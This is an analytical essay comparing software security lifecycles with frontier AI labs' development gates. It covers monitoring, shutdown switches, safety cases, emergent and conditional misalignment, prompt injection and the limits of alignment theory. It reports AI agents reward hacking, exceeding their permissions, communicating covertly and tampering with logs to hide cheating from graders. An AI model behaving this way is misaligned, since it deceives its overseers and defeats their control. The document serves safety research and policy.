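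The same distinction applies to the break-ins by Claude models during testing. When Anthropic resumed its tests, it said that both security faults and misalignment had contributed to the incidents (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). Anthropic changed its training as well as its security. A model that has learned to cheat keeps the habit after release, and it could pass every security check in these frameworks.

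## A development process for model behaviour

A development process for model behaviour needs checkpoints that a model passes or fails based on how it tends to behave. OpenAI described the closest thing to such a process in autumn 2026. It has three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI is fairly clear about the evidence it collects but much less clear about what result would fail a model, and it judges its own work.

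### Training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, while training of its most capable models was on hold. It argued that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past misbehaviour. OpenAI called these initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

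Microsoft does its final security review when a product is nearly finished. OpenAI has to review its models earlier, because a model in training can already run code and use tools.

On 18 November OpenAI followed with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the controls at each stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail. OpenAI trains its models to behave as intended, isolates them from files and networks they do not need, filters dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do so that people can step in. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

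The isolation has three layers. Each job runs in a restricted environment, a virtual machine separates the job from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI still uses teams of agents to attack these barriers, as it did before the October restart.

OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling models more strictly in research than after release. First, the models have not finished their safety training. Second, researchers may run them on a much larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. Third, training involves enormous numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

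The monitoring rules date from 18 August and are meant to catch unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Detectors that use little compute run constantly and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that are slower and use more compute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. They then have 30 minutes to prove it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

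In June, staff let a test continue after an alert. Under the August rule, work must stop if the people responsible are unsure. This rule is the most gate-like of OpenAI's rules because it also names those people and gives them a deadline.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, or one extra chip for every five doing monitored work, though this varies a great deal between jobs. A company pays for an SDL review once per product version but pays for monitoring every hour that a model runs, so whenever chips are scarce, someone will have a reason to suggest monitoring less.

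By November OpenAI was monitoring all use of frontier models in its research systems, not only training and tests that involved tools. If the monitors find that a model has reached the internet, the system now automatically calls the security team and stops the job. OpenAI has also built a central switch called the Control Room. According to 日本時事新聞, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. If the Control Room breaks down, the research models stop.

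The switch addresses the failed shutdown of September, but the 35 seconds start with the order to stop. They don't include the time needed to notice a problem or, when the problem is less obvious than a connection to the internet, the time people need to decide what to do.

### The thresholds and who applies them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states when a model's abilities call for more protection. OpenAI may not sell a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model rated "Critical" also needs strong safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

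These thresholds apply to what a model can do if someone asks, or if it tries. OpenAI does not seem to have published equivalent thresholds for what a model tends to do, such as a cheating rate above which a training run must stop. In August it said only that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group may also check the decisions at each of the three stages, which is weaker than requiring it to. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can pause the training or hold back the release, and in 2026 it did both.

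### Use inside the company

Before a model goes on sale, OpenAI's employees use it for real work. OpenAI treats this step as a major change in risk because the model leaves its isolated environment and can then reach the internet, staff conversations on Slack, the company's source code and the systems that run its products.

To reach this stage, a model must pass two kinds of behavioural test. Some check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave on ordinary tasks. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to supervise than one that cheats without writing it down. OpenAI said on 9 September that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before more staff could use it.

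A model stays in isolation if it fails, and if it passes it still gets the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Employees who use Codex must normally turn on an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them for a decision. Monitoring continues, with special attention to company data being sent where it should not go.

After suspending staff access to its model for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, which it calls "incident-derived evaluations". Good software teams similarly fix a bug and then add a test that will fail if it comes back. This is a sound habit, but it adds tests only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI also began to judge whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result is one nobody would have approved.

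### Release and operation

A public release brings far more users, including some who want the model to do harm. OpenAI therefore runs more tests, including automated attacks on the model's safeguards, and publishes the results in a report called a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

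Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not release a model with an unacceptable residual risk of severe harm until it has added enough protection. Severe harms include any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

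The framework ranks models in three tiers for each of three risks: hacking, weapons and loss of control. At the second tier for loss of control, a model does long and complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection. At the third, it outperforms the best experts at most such work, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory. It has no comparable scale yet for harmful manipulation, a risk it thinks it can manage better by watching how people use a released model.

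OpenAI leans towards caution in two ways. It treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also counted models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it gives no figure for the acceptable level of risk. Two careful people could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results, and an outsider could not tell which had broken the rule.

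The process has no further gate once a model is on sale, but certain events should set off a response. Agents and human reviewers look across many accounts for misuse of the model and misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI investigates any safeguard that fails, even if nobody was harmed, and says it will tell the public when it can. Any employee may propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. On paper, this goes further than California's law, which might not cover an escape that hurts nobody.

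### How a safety case works

The documentation that OpenAI wants before each training run would ideally amount to a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. British regulators formally introduced the idea for nuclear power in 1965, and it later spread to other fields, including cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that brought the idea to AI, proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper counts a system as safe enough if it does not pose an unacceptable risk.

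In addition to the results listed in a test report, a safety case must include an explanation of why those results justify the decision and the assumptions that explanation depends on.

The email assistant falsely told a customer that a supplier had confirmed a delivery date. Suppose the company wants to let it send routine replies without an employee's approval. The company must argue that false assurances will hardly ever reach customers. The numbers in this example are invented.

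| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a false assurance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies | Testers found none in 3,000 test replies | The test messages resemble real ones, and the assistant behaves the same way with both |
| A separate program catches 9 out of 10 false assurances before they go out | It caught 180 of the 200 that testers planted | The planted ones are no easier to catch than real ones |
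| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies mislead a customer | The two claims above, multiplied together | The program does not share the assistant's blind spots |

The argument for the first claim is statistical. If the assistant wrote a false assurance once in every 1,000 replies, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower. The last claim follows by multiplication. At 5,000 replies a month, the company can expect to mislead a customer at most about once every two months. Somebody must then decide whether that is acceptable, because testing cannot settle it.

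The assumptions in the right-hand column matter most. If the checking program is built on the same model as the assistant and shares its factual errors, it might catch none of the assistant's real mistakes. The company could then mislead as many as five customers a month even though every test ran correctly. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer challenge it.

A safety case for a training run would have the same form. The main claim might be that the run can continue without the model doing serious harm outside the laboratory. Supporting claims would cover isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the run in time. Independence is again the hard part, because all three safeguards could fail together if they depend on the same software.

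### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. They work at the University of York, a centre for the study of safety-critical systems. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in nuclear power and aviation. That record gives no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI unless developers also adopt the methods behind it.

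Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases are made at the end of development, when developers argue that a model is safe to release because testers have not found it doing anything dangerous. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm, and good test results are only one part of the argument for its safety.

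The arithmetic of testing supports them. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, by the same reasoning as for the email assistant, which is more than 300,000 years of flying. Engineers rely on the design instead. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. An AI developer can make the same kind of argument about the barriers around a model if they are independent, but not yet about the model's own behaviour, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from the weights.

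Safety engineers start much earlier. They list what could cause harm, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, reduce the risks, and keep revising the analysis until the system is retired. With the email assistant, they would first ask how the company planned to train it. If the company rewards the assistant for satisfying customers quickly, a false reassurance may earn a high score. It is better to discover that before training than to hope 3,000 tests will reveal it afterwards.

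Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning. In one published sketch, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test results, with no argument connecting the two. Other researchers have proposed a separate safety case for pre-training, although choices made then affect every later stage. The same researchers imply that a developer's organisation and culture matter mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, and the June alert supports their view, because the monitoring tool worked but people let the test continue.

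Their last worry is "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the break-in, has criticised safety cases on related grounds and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk from the beginning. Greenblatt could be right about the safety cases companies are likely to write, and Feakins and colleagues about the ones they should write.

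OpenAI concedes much of this. It describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. A more capable model may behave in ways that its predecessor never did, so evidence from the old model is a poor guide to the new one, whereas aircraft engineers can rely on the same physics applying to each new wing.

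This is a fair account of why the task is hard, but it doesn't justify proceeding without a safety case. A nuclear plant operator who cannot make a safety case does not get a licence, even if the reason is a good one. OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer the complaint about timing, because they require a justification during training instead of only at release, but they still start from a model that already exists. The York researchers would want developers to justify what they choose to train and which rewards they use as well.

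### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

The other two leading developers use the same basic scheme, in which a dangerous ability triggers stronger safeguards. According to METR, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs capability thresholds with required safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make weapons. OpenAI describes the same precaution.

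Anthropic went further than OpenAI in the 2025 version of its policy, which required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do a good part of AI research by itself. The case would identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the three companies, notes that high-risk cases would go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors. The February 2026 rewrite that loosened Anthropic's promise to halt also put more weight on regular public risk reports.

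Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them as an early warning. The September 2025 version calls for a review of the safety case before a public launch if a model has reached one of the critical levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use. A plan for dealing with an alert goes to governance bodies "such as" two named safety councils "and/or" a compliance council, so it is unclear which of the three makes the final decision.

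The companies' policies are similar, but only superficially. All twelve policies METR compared contain provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. In an earlier METR comparison, all three companies had conditions for halting development if their safeguards proved inadequate. But each company defines its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, so a model that fails at one developer might pass at another.

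### The gates beside the SDL's

Under the SDL, a product team sets a "bug bar" at the start of a project. Microsoft rates security flaws as critical, important, moderate or low, and a flaw that lets a worm spread without user action has always counted as critical. A typical bar forbids release with any known flaw in the top two categories, and the team may not lower the bar later. At the final security review, a security adviser from outside the product team checks the evidence against the bar. The adviser may pass the product, or pass it with exceptions that the team must fix later. If the adviser refuses, the team has to repair the product or take the dispute to senior executives.

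| | SDL | OpenAI's process | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No known flaw above a severity level fixed at the start | Levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance, but no published limit on how often a model may misbehave | Close for ability, poor for behaviour |
| Evidence | Threat models, code scans, attacks on the product, a list of open flaws | Tests of ability and behaviour, attacks on the safeguards, monitoring records | Close |
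| Reviewer | A security adviser from outside the product team | The Safety Advisory Group, which may check each decision | Fairly close, and both are internal |
| Final decision | The adviser, or senior executives on appeal | Top management, overseen by a board committee | Fairly close |
| If the product fails | The team fixes it or appeals | OpenAI adds safeguards, pauses training or postpones release | Close |
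| After release | A response plan and patches | Monitoring, investigation and disclosure | Close |
| Common standard | One published method that any company can adopt | Each developer writes its own | Poor |

The lack of a pass mark matters most. A bug bar works because engineers can count a product's known flaws and fix all those above the bar. A developer that refused to release any model with a known tendency to misbehave would probably never release one, so it has to accept some rate of misbehaviour and measure it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each has shortcomings.

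This explains why OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is so hard to assess. Nobody outside the company knows what standard OpenAI applied, or whether the next model met that standard or OpenAI changed it.

The lack of an independent reviewer is a subtler problem, because Microsoft did not have one either. Its security advisers were employees, and executives could overrule them. However, anyone could buy a copy of Windows and look for flaws, and many researchers did. Outsiders can examine a model that is still in training only if the developer gives them access.

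OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that test or study AI models, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and what they may publish. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Even so, the pilot goes beyond anything Microsoft offered in 2004. The assessors can embarrass OpenAI, but there is no sign that they can block its decisions.

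A common standard is further off. In October the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, during development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with the companies to define good practice, which might later become the basis for formal standards. AISI says it does not want to impose requirements.

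OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before building a model that crossed the next one. Where a model stood relative to the thresholds would depend partly on how well it predicts text, which every developer already measures. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

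Without shared gates, each company's own gates are less firm than they look. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. A careless competitor could not have lowered the requirements for Windows in this way, because the severity of a flaw in Windows did not depend on what Oracle or IBM had shipped.

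## Why learned behaviour cannot be fixed like a coding flaw

The programmers who searched Windows for flaws in 2002 could correct the faulty lines of code, but an AI developer whose model cheats has no such line to correct. The developer can train the model further, but this may change other behaviour, or hide the cheating from tests without removing it.

### How engineers remove a buffer overflow

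Code Red got into web servers through a buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, and it overflows when the program writes more into it than it can hold. Microsoft's security bulletin traced the flaw to an unchecked buffer in the code that handled web addresses for an indexing service. These two lines in the programming language C contain the same kind of mistake:

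```c
char name[16];
memcpy(name, input, input_length);
```

The first line reserves 16 bytes. The second copies whatever the user sent into them, however long it is. If the user sends 40 bytes, the last 24 land in neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction the program will run. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take over the program. The correction changes one line:

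```c
char name[16];
memcpy_s(name, sizeof(name), input, input_length);
```

When Microsoft (2009) prepared to ban the old function, it explained that the new one also takes the size of the destination. The new function rejects any copy that does not fit. An engineer can be sure that this works for every possible input, because the input either fits in 16 bytes or is rejected.

Engineers can also remove the same mistake from every program a company makes. The SDL bans `memcpy` and similar functions. Microsoft (2012) showed developers how to list every banned call in a program by adding a file called banned.h and recompiling. They then replace each call or redesign the code around it. *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Banned Function Calls* (Howard, 2011) recommends such bans as a good way to remove a significant number of potential flaws.

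Compilers help with the overflows that remain. For example, a compiler can place a secret number next to a buffer and add a check that stops the program if the number changes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java go further by preventing ordinary code from writing outside a buffer. In their *Secure by Design Alert* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urge manufacturers to eliminate this whole class of flaw.

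### Where the same repair fails for a model

The engineers knew what rule the code had broken, found the line responsible, changed only that line and checked the result for every input. Each of these steps is difficult when the problem is a model that cheats on its tasks.

| Step | Buffer overflow | Model that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Never write more than the buffer holds | Do not cheat, which depends on what the person setting the task wanted |
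| Find the fault | One line of code | A tendency spread across the weights |
| Correct it | Change that line | Train the model further, which changes many weights at once |
| Check the correction | Two cases cover every input | Tests cover a small sample of possible inputs |

A rule against all shortcuts would forbid some that users want. A model asked to write a sorting program may use a library that already sorts, and most users would be pleased. Copying the answer from the grader's files is also a shortcut, but it is cheating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that developers often want models to find shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. Developers can forbid particular tricks, but they will miss any that nobody has thought of.

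Windows, like AI models, never had a complete specification. Engineers could still fix its buffer overflows because no program should write past the end of a buffer, whatever the program is for. Developers have no equally simple rule against cheating by an AI model.

### How training on one behaviour changes others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many other kinds.

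The effect did not appear when the researchers trained the model on secure answers to the same requests. It also did not appear in their tests when they trained the model on the same insecure code but the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had picked up the malicious intention implied by the unexplained flaws.

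The effect is real but less common than the best-known figures suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

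GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on this test. But only two of twelve open-weight models showed the effect in both of their training runs. Those two were among the largest tested, with more than 200 billion weights each, so the effect may still be a concern for frontier developers, whose models are also large.

Training on wrong answers can trigger the same problem as training on insecure code. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After learning bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow field. Its bad behaviour spread beyond that field too,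 although it had received only scores and no bad examples to copy.

In an experiment closer to what AI developers do by accident, Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks. The model deceived people and sabotaged oversight more, though it did not become malicious in general. A developer that unintentionally rewards cheating might therefore get a model that is also harder to supervise.

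Researchers disagree about why training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe three kinds of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a malicious character that the model could already imitate, the model may respond to the intention its examples imply, or the training process itself may favour broad changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for looking at the training data instead, and criticises other work for explaining models as if they were people. Domingues and colleagues note that each account is based on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another. Until somebody does, a developer cannot reliably predict what else will change when it trains away a fault.

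### Finding the fault and correcting it

Researchers can sometimes find what drives a behaviour inside a model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned versions removed much of their misbehaviour.

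*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds evidence that the location of misalignment is fairly consistent across models. It compares several models fine-tuned on different narrow tasks, looking at their attention heads, which move information between words. It ranks the heads in each model by their connection with misalignment, and three of the top five locations are the same in every model.

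These findings weaken the claim that a learned fault has no specific location. But an engineer cannot safely delete a component as if it were a faulty line of code. A model that could not represent a malicious character would probably be worse at writing a thriller or recognising a fraud. Wang and colleagues also had to limit how strongly they adjusted each component, because adjusting it too much made the answers incoherent. They accepted up to 10% incoherent answers, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a security patch.

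A small amount of further training can correct learned behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 200 good examples. Their test then found no misalignment. This is the best evidence that developers can repair learned behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues then showed that such a repair can look more complete than it is. They further trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the models gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the original programming tasks, some of the bad behaviour came back. They call this conditional misalignment, and they found it after several other remedies too.

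| Model and training | Cue in the question | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | Answer formatted as code | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with 10% good conversation | Answer formatted as code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
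| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The fish figure is for a single question, and 0.41% is low, so further training did far more good than mixing. Even so, the models given these remedies would all have passed a standard test. The testers found the remaining faults because they had created the training data and knew which cues to try, such as asking the fish model about a fishing trip. A frontier model learns from so much material that its developer cannot know every cue that matters.

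Researchers have also not found an easy way to teach the narrow skill without the wider effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested different training schedules on one narrow task. None clearly produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping training early. In five of their seven affected training runs, the model had acquired at least 90% of the skill before they could detect broader misalignment.

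The two results are compatible, since a model whose training is stopped early has usually learned a little less. But when Schreiber and Goldstein gave hostile prompts to one of the models they had stopped early, it behaved like the fully trained version. For that model at least, early stopping had hidden the fault on the ordinary test.

A model's overall score can also improve while some of its faults get worse. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 sets of training data and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment differed widely in how they misbehaved. A developer that looks only at the total could therefore record an improvement when dangerous advice falls and deception rises by a smaller amount.

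### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Engineers had to separate data from instructions once before, in databases. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build a command by joining pieces of text, one of which a visitor has typed:

```
"SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types a name, the database looks up a telephone number. But a visitor can also type a quotation mark followed by more SQL, and the database will treat the extra text as part of the command. This is SQL injection. The remedy is a parameterised query, which leaves a space for the name and sends the name separately:

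```
"SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?"
```

The database fixes the structure of the command without using the visitor's text, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to look up. Buffer overflows often involve the same confusion between data and instructions, because bytes that arrive as data control what the program does.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, and many security specialists assume it has a similar solution. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this assumption is dangerous. A database can handle commands and values separately, but a language model receives both as one series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one.

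Developers can mark which text is data, train a model to prioritise the user's instructions, or search for suspicious phrases. David C thinks these measures help but add a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't enforce.

He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy is a program that acts on someone else's behalf, and a confused deputy is one that an outsider has tricked into misusing its powers. Engineers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that with a language model they should assume it will persist and use ordinary code to limit the damage. For example, while a model is reading material from an outsider, it should have no more power than that outsider. If the remaining risk is too great, the company should not use a language model for the job.

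Programmers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010. Better tools and safer defaults then made the flaw rare in websites. David C fears that prompt injection attacks will surge in the same way, but without a fix as complete.

His argument is convincing for current models, but a future model might have separate channels for instructions and data. He says only that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

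### What training taught OpenAI's models

No outside attacker confused the models that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026. OpenAI traced their behaviour to several causes, including the difficulty of the test and habits that training had rewarded.

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of those may have had no solution. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that could reason for longer were more likely to break the rules. OpenAI could not simply remove this persistence through training, because it is useful when a task is hard but possible.

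Training had also rewarded cheating. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its tools could not set one. It exceeded its permissions to change the time and was also rewarded.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says its training runs are too large for it to ensure that a model can solve every task as intended. If a model can finish a task only by breaking the rules, it can earn full marks by cheating but gets none if it is honest.

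OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident and found that both this sort of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent during training. The timing supports OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it, and the company writes only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

The message board seems to have come from a useful skill. OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents, which communicate through an official messaging tool. It believes the habit of cooperating spread to tasks in which the agents had no such tool and should have worked alone. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, increased sharply. The original training had a good purpose, unlike the insecure code in Betley's experiment, so a developer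 could still have this problem after removing every bad example from its data.

Some agents kept working long after they had found the answers. They had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing. This kind of behaviour is hard to remove by correcting one grader, because the agents were acting on a guess about what the grader would check.

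OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. Patching a task so that the trick no longer works usually makes sense, and is close to ordinary software repair. But the model may still have the tendency that earlier rewards strengthened, even after a patch removes the opportunity to act on it. OpenAI is therefore also adding graders that judge how a model did a task, which brings back the difficulty of telling a clever shortcut from a cheat.

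Training with these graders could also reinforce the wrong behaviour. In July, some of the agents tried to erase or alter records of their actions so that an automated grader would not notice their cheating. OpenAI found that none of these attempts affected what its graders and monitors saw. But if one succeeded during training, the model would be rewarded for hiding its cheating, and training would strengthen that behaviour too.

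### Whether some prompt can always bring the behaviour out

Experiments can show that a particular repair failed, but not that every repair must fail. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) tried to prove a more general limit in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They claim, roughly, that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out.

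They treat a model as a mixture of two parts, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P, the model's probability of producing any given text, combines a bad part, P₋, and a good part, P₊. The bad part has weight α before any prompt. Each sentence the model produces gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad part's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. Each extra sentence typical of the bad part provides, on average, more than β units of evidence that the text came from that part.

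The theorem then guarantees that for any small number ε, a prompt exists that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs about this many sentences:

n = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

A model continues the kind of text it has been given, so each typical bad sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by roughly e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and after three sentences the bad part is about three times as likely as the good part. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the formula gives 4.9, so the attacker needs only one more sentence.

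Other defences also force the attacker to write more. When a conversation starts with an instruction to behave well, the extra length is proportional to the length of the instruction. Choosing the best of several answers helps less. In the example, choosing the best of 100 would add about one sentence to the attack.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, that had been trained to behave well. It began to turn disagreeable after about three sentences, close to their prediction. However, nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they trained a second model to behave badly and used it as a substitute for that part.

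The theorem applies only to a model with a bad part that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. A model that produced one random bad sentence in a million, with no tendency to continue, would not meet these conditions, so the theorem does not show that a behaviour can return merely because it has some probability. The attacker must also be free to write a long enough prompt. The theorem assumes that the model's weights no longer change and that no separate system interferes with its internal activity or blocks what it does.

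Later research has mostly worked around these assumptions without refuting the theorem. Wolf and colleagues recommended controlling a model while it runs, as Wang and colleagues did in their experiments with the toxic component. David C's advice to limit a model's powers works even if the theorem applies, because it prevents harm after a prompt has succeeded. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead examines how much any training method could improve a given model, as measured by a given reward. It assumes an ideal reward, which nobody has for a rule like "do not cheat".

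Some of Dubiński and colleagues' results look much like what the theorem predicts. They trained GPT-4.1 on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character so that the model wouldn't take on the role without it. When the instruction was absent, most of the trained models said they were Hitler in at most 1% of answers. When it was present, they said so almost every time. Some also said this when told never to adopt an unexpected character. These results don't confirm the theorem, because the researchers had themselves trained the models to connect the instruction with the behaviour.

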